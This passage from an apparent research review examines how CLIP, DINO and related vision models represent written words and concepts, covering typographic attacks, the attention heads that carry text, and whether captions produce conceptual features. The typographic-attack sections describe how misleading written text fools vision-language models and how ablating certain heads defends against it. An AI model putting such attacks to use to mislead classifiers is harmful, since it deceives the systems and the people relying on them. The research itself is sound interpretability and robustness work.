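The researchers chose texts that worked well, so a random word would probably do worse. They found three of the four texts by looking at neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to waste containers also responds to the words "trash" and "garbage". In these cases, the researchers used what they had seen of a neuron to correctly predict how to change the model's output. Most neuron labels have not been tested this way.

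The attacks also show that words and photographs share features. The linear probe learned its classes from photographs, without the text encoder. "Meow" isn't part of the name "Siamese cat", and few photographs of cats contain the word, so it must activate some of the same features as photographs of cats. This argument is weaker for "trash", because the word may appear on some of the waste containers in ImageNet.

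Goh and colleagues also gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a written colour word. People answer more slowly when the word and the ink conflict. CLIP cannot take more time, and it made many errors in zero-shot classification. Whether these count as errors depends on the task. For a model trained to match images with captions, "green" is a reasonable match for a picture of the word "green" in red ink.

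Newer models are still vulnerable to typographic attacks. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which these attacks reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. Training on more data does not necessarily help. Lin and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.37 between images of words and the same words as text for a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, compared with 0.32 for OpenAI's. A model they trained on 107 million pairs, after removing every image with detected text, scored only 0.16.

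### Separating spelling from meaning

If one feature encoded both a written word and the thing it names, it would be hard to remove the effect of the writing without also removing the model's ability to recognise the thing. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) tested how closely CLIP's responses to written words are connected to its recognition of the things they name.

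First, they used only the image encoder to match photographs with pictures of written class names. It chose the correct name for 15.6% of photographs from 365 scene names, and for 10.6% from 1,000 ImageNet names. Chance would give 0.3% and 0.1%, so the image encoder does connect written words with what they name. This connection is much weaker than the one between photographs and names processed by the text encoder, which gave 37.3% and 56.7% on the same tasks.

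CLIP can also recognise the spelling of strings that have no meaning. Given a picture of random letters, it found the same string among 20,000 candidates in 62% of cases, compared with 76% for real words.

Materzyńska and colleagues then trained two matrices that each keep only part of the 512-dimensional embedding. The "learn to spell" matrix keeps 64 dimensions that are useful for reading, and "forget to spell" keeps 256 dimensions in which a picture stays the same when someone writes on it. These are the accuracies in percent:

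| Task | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify ordinary photographs | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Classify photographs with text drawn on them | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Match a rendered real word with its text | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Match a rendered nonsense string with its text | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |

Spelling and visual recognition therefore depend on largely different directions in the embedding. The second matrix was trained with only computer-drawn text, but it also raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of real objects with misleading labels.

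This is compatible with neurons that respond to both words and things. The written word "pizza" could add two vectors to the embedding, one for its letters and one that photographs of pizza also produce. Removing the first would stop the model from reading the word but leave some of its meaning. This might partly explain why "forget to spell" scores lower on photographs with text (40.6%) than on ordinary ones (50.4%), though the text also covers part of the object.

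### Where in the network reading happens

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) examined which layers encode written words in CLIP models of five sizes. They drew a wrong class name on each picture and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other the written word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually across the layers. Accuracy for words stayed low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99%.

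The probes measure only what has reached the class token, so the patches could contain information about the letters much earlier. To find out how this information reaches the class token, Hufe and colleagues measured the share of each attention head's attention to the patches that goes to patches with text. In the Base model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All were in the second half of the model, and the probe's accuracy for words began to rise quickly only after them.

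The researchers then tested whether these heads cause the attacks to work. They increased the share of its input that each head takes from the class token itself and reduced the other shares in proportion. For example, if a head takes 20% of its input from the class token, 60% from the patches with text and 20% from the other patches, raising the class token's share to 80% reduces the others to 15% and 5%. The attacks became less effective as the class token's share grew. Removing the heads' contributions to the class token entirely raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point. This involved at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

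In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found such heads without using class labels. They trained a sparse dictionary on the attention layers in the last fifth of the network, with separate entries for each head. In some heads, most entries respond to pictures of one kind of object, while in others they respond to pictures that have only writing in common, such as pictures containing the similarly spelled "Tamron" and "Tabor". When the researchers stopped the second group of heads from attending to the image patches, average accuracy over five models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of labelled objects. On ordinary pictures, it fell from 81.5% to 80.5%.

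TextSpan had already found a head for letters in layer 22 of a 24-layer CLIP model, which fits these results. The experiments show how information about writing reaches the class token, but not where in the network the word "trash" becomes connected with pictures of waste containers.

### Word meaning without captions

When Goh and colleagues compared rendered words in CLIP, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "French", "Francis" and "Paris". Some of these are related to France in meaning and some only look similar, so a test of word meaning has to control for spelling.

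In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 14 models, 11 of which had learned from images without captions or labels. They drew each of 1,481 words and names and 80 made-up words on the same 96 text-free photographs. The font, size, colour and position varied between photographs but were the same for every word on a given photograph.

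Each picture had a control with a scrambled word. The researchers broke the shape of the lettering down into wave patterns, shifted these at random and put them back together. The result is a textured patch in the same place and colour as the word, but without letters. If $x_s\oplus w$ is photograph $s$ with the word $w$ on it and $x_s\oplus\tilde w_s$ is the scrambled version, the word's average effect on the embedding $f$ is

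$$\hat\tau_w=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(x_s\oplus w)-f(x_s\oplus\tilde w_s)\big]$$

Subtracting the average effect of all the words in the vocabulary $V$ gives the word direction:

$$\tau_w=\hat\tau_w-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\hat\tau_v$$

The second step, as in the comparison by Goh and colleagues, removes what all words have in common as pictures. Suppose that "germany", "berlin" and "banana" have the average effects (9, 1), (9, 2) and (9, −3). The cosine similarity of "germany" is 0.99 with "berlin" and 0.91 with "banana", so both words seem closely related to it. After we subtract the average of the three, (9, 0), the similarities are 1 and −1.

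The researchers then checked whether a word's partner, such as a country's capital, was among its ten nearest neighbours out of 1,560. They also measured how many of a noun's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category, such as animals or food. To control for spelling, they excluded related word forms and checked that pairs with related meanings shared hardly more letters than random pairs of the same length. They also sorted the nouns into four groups by spelling, with equal numbers from each category in every group. These are some of the results, in percent:

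| Model | Trained with | Capital found | Synonym found | Word one letter away found | Noun neighbours in same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | Images alone | 60.0 | 10.0 | 62.0 | 30.8 |
| DINOv3-H | Images alone | 60.0 | 6.0 | 60.7 | 26.9 |
| DINOv3-L | Images alone | 11.7 | 1.3 | 82.0 | 22.3 |
| DINOv3-B | Images alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.3 | 19.4 |
| DINOv2-G | Images alone | 0.0 | 1.3 | 36.7 | 18.1 |
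| CLIP-B | Captions | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.3 | 29.7 |
| SigLIP2-B | Captions | 18.3 | 6.0 | 94.7 | 31.8 |
| Untrained transformer | Nothing | 1.7 | 0.7 | 33.3 | 18.3 |
| Chance | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The two largest DINOv3 models clearly represent something about what words mean, and DINOv3-L does so weakly. The other eight models trained only on images, including the masked autoencoders, performed about the same as the untrained transformer.

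Given 60 countries, the large DINOv3 models found the capitals of 36 and CLIP-B found the capitals of 33, a difference too small to matter. When the researchers started from the capital and looked for the country, the DINOv3 models did worse than before and CLIP-B did better. CLIP-B is a Base-size model, and the DINOv3 model of that size found no capitals.

CLIP-B may lead on synonyms because the models learn different kinds of words. The researchers split 150 of the words with synonyms evenly into concrete and abstract ones and counted those for which a search in either direction succeeded. DINOv3-7B succeeded for 17 concrete words but only 5 abstract ones, DINOv3-H for 14 and 3, and CLIP-B for 15 and 17. Models may learn from images mainly about words for things that people can photograph, and from captions about other words too. However, the counts are small.

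Spelling still matters more than meaning in all of these models. Researchers tested whether a word was closer to its synonym or to a similarly spelled word, such as whether "torch" was closer to "flashlight" or to "touch". The synonym was closer in 17 of 150 cases for DINOv3-7B and 13 for CLIP-B, compared with about 120 for language models that received the words as text. None of the vision models reliably placed words closer to their synonyms than to their opposites either.

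### Matching words with pictures of things

Words could be close to related words without any connection to what they name. To test for this connection, Gjølbye and colleagues compared the word directions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as "tiger", with directions for the objects themselves. They averaged the embeddings of about 50 photographs of each class and subtracted the average over all 1,000 classes. They then compared the two kinds of direction without training any mapping between them:

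| Model | Average cosine similarity | Right class among the ten nearest of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-H | 0.234 | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.120 | 32.5% |
| DINOv3-L | 0.025 | 12.0% |
| CLIP-B | 0.237 | 85.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.184 | 63.0% |
| Untrained transformer | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The result for DINOv3-H is striking because the model was not trained to match words with objects. The average similarity was still 0.230 when the researchers used only photographs without detected text, so the word "tiger" written on some of the tiger photographs can't explain the result. The researchers could not explain why DINOv3-H did so much better than DINOv3-7B, the larger model it had learned to imitate.

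The connection between a written word and the thing it names appears very late in the network. In CLIP-B, the right class was among the ten nearest for 5.5% of words one layer before the end and 85.5% after the last layer. In DINOv3-H, the share rose from 5.0% to 64.5% over the last four layers. In SigLIP2-B, it was already 46.5% one layer before the end. In most of these models, a word's letters seem to reach the class token some layers before the word is connected with the thing it names.

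The large DINOv3 models showed less ability to combine words. In another test, the researchers drew two clues on a picture, such as "input", which should distinguish a microphone from a speaker, and "sound", which should distinguish it from a camera. CLIP-B was the only model in which both clues significantly helped to identify the right word. The difference between the vectors for a country and its capital points in a similar direction for different countries, but adding this difference to a country's vector did not find the capital more often than searching near the country.

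### Text in DINOv3's training pictures

DINOv3 was trained without captions, but its training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, which often contain writing on signs and packaging or text added by users. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that a model could learn what written words mean from the objects around them or from other words in the same image, but they do not establish which happened.

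DINO's training matches the outputs for different crops of one image, so it could link written words to the things they name. If one crop of a zoo photograph shows a tiger and another shows the sign on its enclosure, training moves their outputs closer together, so the sign works a little like a caption. A travel poster that says "Berlin, Germany" could connect the two names in the same way without showing anything typical of either. This would explain how a model without captions could learn about capitals, which are hard to recognise from pictures alone. One could test this explanation by training the same model on the same images with all the text removed.

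Size alone does not make a vision model connect written words with their meanings. DINOv2-G and Web-DINO-1B, both trained only on images, each have at least a billion parameters, and neither made this connection.

Gjølbye and colleagues also trained ten of the models further on images with captions, leaving out every image with detected text. Most of the models changed little, but in DINOv3-H the share of synonyms found rose from about 2% to 11% when the researchers used only four pictures of each word. The same model became worse at finding capitals. The captions may have made existing knowledge easier to detect or taught the model something new.

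It is also unclear whether typographic attacks would work on DINOv3. The tests average over 96 pictures and subtract the effect common to all words, so they can detect an effect too small to change how the model classifies a single picture. The common effect made up only 27% of the words' average squared effect in CLIP-B, the lowest share of any model, compared with a median of 88% across all 14. A more direct test would repeat the experiment by Goh and colleagues by training a linear probe on DINOv3-H with ordinary photographs, then writing "trash" on new ones.

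## Whether captions are what produces conceptual features

The two largest DINOv3 models connect written words with the things they name, although they learned from images alone. Captions are therefore not the only possible source of conceptual features. They may still be the usual source, but CLIP also differs from the models it is compared with in other ways:

| Possible cause | Reason to suspect it | Comparison that would isolate it |
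|---|---|---|
| Captions | CLIP-type models train on them and DINO models don't | The same images and architecture, with and without captions |
| Number and variety of images | The first CLIP had 400 million web images, the first DINO 1.28 million from ImageNet | One training method on different image collections |
| Model size | Among the DINOv3 models, only the largest clearly connect words with meanings | One method and one collection at several sizes |
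| Method of searching | Researchers picked striking features in CLIP, then looked for them in DINOv2 | The same search starting from each model |

These causes can also interact. If captions help a small model a lot but a large one hardly at all, the result of a test at one scale won't hold at the other.

### The same images with and without captions

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of captions. They trained a CLIP and a DINO model from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of image-caption pairs. Both were Base-size transformers with 16-pixel patches, and both went through the images 20 times. DINO never received the captions. The researchers then trained linear probes on each model and on the official releases, with these accuracies in percent:

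| Test | Official CLIP | Official DINO | Retrained CLIP | Retrained DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Car models | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flower species | 89.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |

The official CLIP's lead over the official DINO on ImageNet disappears when both models are trained on the same images, and on flowers CLIP falls slightly behind. Those two leads probably came from the training images. The lead on cars hardly changes (19.6 points before, 20.6 after), so captions are the likely cause there. On birds the lead grows from 3.9 to 9.3 points, perhaps because the official DINO was trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds.

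Captions of car pictures often name the make and model, so CLIP's training rewards it for telling apart silver saloons of different makes. DINO is trained only to recognise the same picture after cropping and recolouring. Flower species often differ in colour and shape, which a model can learn without seeing their names.

A conceptual feature must group related images as well as tell similar cars apart. To see what each model groups together, Liu and colleagues searched the 10 million images for pairs with a similarity score above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that scored high in CLIP showed the same type of object or the same written text, even in different styles and settings. The pairs that scored high in DINO shared colours or a visual style, and DINO was also less sensitive to orientation. This fits the idea that captions teach a model to group by meaning, but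 the study shows only a few example pairs and doesn't report how many of the pairs it found fit this description.

An appendix reports that embeddings of pictures showing different letters or digits had an average similarity of 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separates the characters better. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.478 and 0.497. Liu and colleagues take the second result as a sign that DINO is more sensitive to visual structure, but a difference of 0.019 is too small to support that. The first result is more reliable, because if DINO gave all pictures more similar embeddings, its average for patterns would also have been higher than CLIP's. However, a letter such as A has hardly any meaning, so the first result is evidence that captions teach a model to read rather than evidence that they teach it concepts.

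The researchers also connected each encoder to a language model and asked the combined model questions about pictures. With Vicuna, CLIP led by 7.5 points on questions that required reading, and the two encoders were within half a point of each other on everything else. With Qwen2, CLIP's lead on reading shrank to 3.8 points, but it gained a 3.9-point lead on general questions. How much captions help depends partly on the language model that uses the encoder.

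Ten million images is a fortieth of the number used to train the first CLIP, and Liu and colleagues name scale as their main limitation. They also used the same learning rate for both methods, which may suit one better than the other. Most importantly, they compared embeddings and test scores, not neurons or sparse features. Nobody has searched this pair of models for features that respond to countries, themes or viewpoints, although comparing them would be much fairer than comparing the official CLIP and DINOv2.

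### Two billion images without captions

At a larger scale, captions lose most of their advantage on question answering. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2's method to train image-only models, called Web-DINO, on two billion web images. They also trained CLIP models of the same sizes on the same images with their captions. The models had one to seven billion parameters, compared with fewer than 100 million for the Base-size models.

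Each encoder was frozen and connected to the language model Llama-3 8B through a small network that translates the encoder's output. The small network and the language model were then trained on questions about pictures and tested on 16 sets of questions. CLIP's scores stopped improving at about three billion parameters, while Web-DINO's average kept rising and passed CLIP's at five billion. Masked autoencoders trained on the same images also improved with size, so this improvement doesn't depend on DINO's method.

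The variety of images also mattered. When the researchers trained Web-DINO on ImageNet alone, it scored lower, and larger models did no better than small ones. This is a good reason to doubt any comparison between CLIP and a model trained on ImageNet.

The clearest remaining advantage of CLIP was in reading text and charts. To find out whether this came from captions, Fan and colleagues used another model to select the pictures that contained any text (50.3% of the total) or only those with charts, tables or documents (1.3%). They trained a two-billion-parameter Web-DINO on each selection, repeating the pictures so that every model processed two billion in all:

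| Model | Training images | Average | General questions | Knowledge | Spatial and visual detail | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All | 53.0 | 72.2 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | All | 50.8 | 72.8 | 47.1 | 56.4 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | Those with text | 53.4 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | Charts and documents | 53.7 | 70.7 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 40.4 |

The model trained on charts and documents saw each of about 26 million images about 77 times and outperformed CLIP on text and charts without using captions. The choice of images affected this score more than captions did. The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP, because the researchers didn't train a CLIP model on the same selections of images.

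Models trained with captions do seem to need far fewer parameters. The largest Web-DINO, with seven billion parameters, averaged 55.2 after processing eight billion images. SigLIP, with about 400 million parameters, averaged 55.4 at the same image size, though it had processed more than five times as many images.

These results don't show that Web-DINO has CLIP's conceptual features. An encoder could have separate features for skulls, hearses and tombstones but none for death. Llama already associates all three with death, so it could still answer a question about a picture's mood if the encoder represented the objects. The test measures what a language model can extract after training, which could be the same whether or not the encoder groups objects by theme.

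Web-DINO was trained without captions, but captions may still have influenced which pictures it was trained on. Its images come from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's data, which OpenAI had collected by searching for words in captions.

### Categories without captions

DINOv2 groups some classes of object into broader categories. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using ImageNet. They recorded which ImageNet classes activated each feature, then found the smallest WordNet category that contains all of these classes. A feature's coverage is

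$$\mathrm{coverage}=\frac{\text{classes that activate the feature}}{\text{ImageNet classes in that category}}$$

If a feature fires for three of ImageNet's five shark and ray classes, its coverage is 0.6. If it also fires for teapots, the smallest category containing all four classes might have 800, and coverage drops to 4/800 = 0.005. Because one unrelated class can lower the score this much, a high value is hard to reach by accident.

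Of 491,520 sparse features, 479 had coverage above 0.99. Only 6 of 491,520 random directions did, and none of the 61,440 original entries of the class token. A feature that fires for a single class automatically gets full coverage, so the 479 may include detectors for one kind of object. But layer 36 alone had 90 features that fired for several classes and covered their category completely, including features for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays.

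Goh and colleagues had found a similar hierarchy in CLIP, where one neuron contributed to identifying several species of bird. DINOv2's features are evidence that captions are not necessary for this kind of grouping. But whales look alike, and images of warships share a similar shape and a grey sea, so visual similarity alone could explain these groups. A harder test would use categories whose members look different, such as musical instruments, which include drums and flutes.

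The study can't test for countries or themes, because WordNet's categories describe what kind of thing an object is. A skull and a hearse are both associated with death, but they share only a very general category. DINOv2's training data also resembles ImageNet, so ImageNet's categories may be unusually easy to find in the model.

### Connections between features

Models could contain similar features and still combine them differently. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) compared how features connect across layers in CLIP, DINO and a transformer trained on class labels. It used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. A cross-layer transcoder turns the input of each feed-forward layer into a sparse list of features, and predicts the layer's output from the features of that layer and all earlier layers.

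Each feature therefore has a vector that it reads and vectors that it writes to later layers. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=p_{st}\,\Big(\sum_l d_{s,l}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

where $d_{s,l}$ is what $s$ writes at layer $l$, $e_t$ is what $t$ reads, the sum runs over the layers between them, and $p_{st}$ is how often both are active together. If "fur" writes a vector that matches "dog" with a dot product of 2, and both are active 3% of the time, the connection has a strength of 0.06. A "grid" feature with a dot product of 3 that is active together with "dog" only 0.1% of the time gets 0.003. The researchers call the resulting network of features a concept circuit.

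To check the connections, they took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the ten most strongly connected features for each class with their averages:

| Model | Original accuracy | Ten random features averaged out | Ten most connected averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Class-trained | 70% | 66% | 44% |

The connected features clearly matter in CLIP and the class-trained model. In DINO the effect is much smaller, so either DINO spreads information about a class over more features or the transcoder describes DINO less well. The researchers tuned the transcoder's settings on a CLIP model and reused them for the others, which makes the second explanation plausible.

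Chen, Li and Peng then added up the connections by layer. CLIP's were dense among the deep layers, DINO's were strongest between the early and middle layers, and the class-trained model's were mostly between neighbouring layers. In the class-trained model, a "cat" feature appeared as early as layer 8. They conclude that CLIP relies on high-level concepts and DINO on colours and textures.

This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found using image pairs, but the three models are off-the-shelf and differ in both captions and training data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A connection between deep layers doesn't necessarily involve concepts. The method also follows only the feed-forward layers, so it misses the attention heads, which contribute much of CLIP's embedding.

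In the same study, the class-trained model had a graffiti feature strongly connected to freight cars and a bird feeder feature strongly connected to hummingbirds. The researchers call these links spurious because the two features were rarely active together in pictures of the class. A network can evidently learn thematic links between things that look nothing alike without captions, though this one had class labels to learn from.

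### Whether different models converge

If all good models end up with the same representation, captions can only speed up what a model would learn from images anyway. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, converge on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that this happens because pictures and sentences record the same world, and because fewer representations remain suitable as a model has to handle more tasks.

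To measure agreement between a vision model and a language model, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to the first and the pictures' captions to the second, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. If two of the vision model's ten neighbours for a lighthouse picture are also among the language model's ten for its caption, that item scores 0.2. Neighbours chosen at random would score about 0.01.

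Language and vision models had more similar representations when either model was better. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were also more similar to each other. CLIP's representations were more similar to those of language models than other vision models' were, but the similarity fell after further training on ImageNet classes. So even if this hypothesis is right, captions seem to make a vision model group things more like a language model does.

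Two studies from 2026 found weaknesses in the evidence for convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Vectors with many dimensions match partly by chance when there are few pictures, and some of the models had eight times as many dimensions as there were pairs. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which raises the scores of deeper models because they have more layers to pair.

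The remedy is to shuffle the captions many times, so that no picture has its own, and to record the score $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.36 becomes 0.04/0.64 ≈ 0.06. With a threshold of 0.01, it would be about 0.39. For CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry* (2026) is a later study of the same distinction.

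*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among 15 million, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. It stayed stable only when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of the total.

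More detailed captions didn't close the gap. On ImageNet pictures, agreement stopped improving when captions reached 100 to 250 words. Measured on the full ordering of similarities, it was then little more than half the agreement between two vision models. Perhaps pictures and text organise details differently, as the car example suggests.

This study's most useful evidence about captions comes from a control that compared models for the same kind of data. These pairs, including DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still had agreement scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. CLIP was trained with captions and DINOv2 without them, yet they agree far more than DINOv2 and a language model do, so much of CLIP's organisation probably comes from the pictures. But a dense collection contains many near-copies and similar scenes, which any decent vision model would place together. The score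 could therefore be high even if the two models disagreed about how to group pictures by concept, such as pictures of funerals.

Vision and language models can reach this coarse agreement without captions. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) trained one network on images alone and another on text alone, both from scratch, and reached a score of 0.130 with the original protocol. Fan and colleagues found that Web-DINO agreed more with language models as it was trained on more images. In both cases, the agreement could come from broad categories such as animals and buildings. A theme can span several such categories, so these scores can't show whether models converge on themes.

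### Predicting brain activity and emotional reactions

Another approach is to compare how well different models predict brain responses to pictures. Wang, Kay and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating natural language into vision models improves prediction and understanding*, used brain scans of people looking at photographs of real scenes. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, they fitted a model that predicts the response from CLIP's features, then tested it on new photographs. CLIP's features explained up to 78% of the variance in these responses. In higher visual areas, they also explained more unique variance (variance the other models did not explain) than the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet or a text-only language model.

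The 78% figure is for the best voxel, not an average. The comparison with ResNet also doesn't separate the effect of captions from the effect of the amount of data. A later version of the work, *Natural language supervision with a large and diverse dataset builds better models* (2023), added comparisons that control for the size and diversity of the data, and credits both captions and diverse data.

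Brain-prediction results call for caution. In controlled comparisons among 224 models, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) found that many predicted brain activity about equally well, although their representations clearly differed. The researchers suspect that the usual fitting methods are too flexible. A fitted model can weight features freely, so it could combine separate features for flowers, black clothes and coffins to predict a voxel's response to funerals as well as a model with a single funeral feature would.

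Brain data also can't show why a model resembles the brain. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) report in *High-level visual representations in the human brain* that higher visual areas align with large language models too. A description of a scene and a picture of it share much of their content, so a model might match the brain because it represents that content, however it learned it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore added data from patients with brain lesions in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, and conclude that language does influence human vision. That would make it less surprising if captions brought CLIP closer to the brain, but the finding is about people rather than CLIP.

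Emotional reactions provide a better controlled test. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (2025) used nine models trained on the same 15 million images. Each of three model sizes had a version trained on images alone, one trained with captions, and one that combined both methods. The image-only versions were significantly worse at predicting how people feel about pictures. Neither the images nor the architecture can explain this, so captions probably help a model represent something relevant to those feelings. However, the image-only models used SimCLR, an older method than DINOv2's, and 15 million images is a small collection.

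An earlier study, *CLIP knows image aesthetics* (2022), found a similar advantage in predicting how attractive people find a photograph. Two CLIP models trained on about 12 and 15 million image-caption pairs did better than a model of the same architecture trained on about 14 million labelled images, so the number of images is unlikely to explain the advantage. But the images were also different, and the pictures people caption may be more attractive than those in labelled collections.

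### How strong the case is for each kind of feature

For cultural entities, the case for captions is fairly strong but mostly indirect. Captions often name the country that a flag or landmark stands for, and CLIP's gain on car models, where the pictures were the same, shows how much a model can learn when captions name what is in the pictures. The failed search for CLIP's Brazil feature in DINOv2 also supports the case, though it could have missed a feature split into several entries. However, the large DINOv3 models place many countries near their capitals, which they probably learned from writing in the pictures. A model may therefore need some form of language to learn about countries, but that language doesn't necessarily have to come from captions.

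The evidence that captions produce conceptual features is weaker for themes. The study of emotional reactions is the best evidence that captions help, but it measured predictions rather than features. An image-only model could also learn a theme from objects that appear together, and the class-trained model linked graffiti to freight cars without captions. The missing accident feature in DINOv2 is a single case from a search that began with CLIP. Captions may make theme features more common or more general, but no experiment has shown that a model needs captions to learn them.

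The role of captions varies across relations and quantities. Captions seem unnecessary for viewpoint, since models trained on images alone represent geometry well and one shared dictionary had an entry for objects seen from above. Captions also don't reliably teach spatial relations, because CLIP models stayed at chance on left and right even when every caption stated a relation. A feature for sequence hasn't been established, since the "before and after" neuron may only detect borders.

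Number is different, because a model can tell two dots from three without captions, but among the five models with detailed scores, only CLIP and SigLIP reliably connected digits with fingers and dots. Captions could explain this, since they use the same word for a number in all three forms, but CLIP and SigLIP also trained on far more varied images than some of the others. The test would be worth repeating on the CLIP and DINO models that Liu and colleagues retrained. If the direction from 2 to 3 carried over from digits to fingers in their CLIP but not in their DINO, captions would be the only plausible cause.
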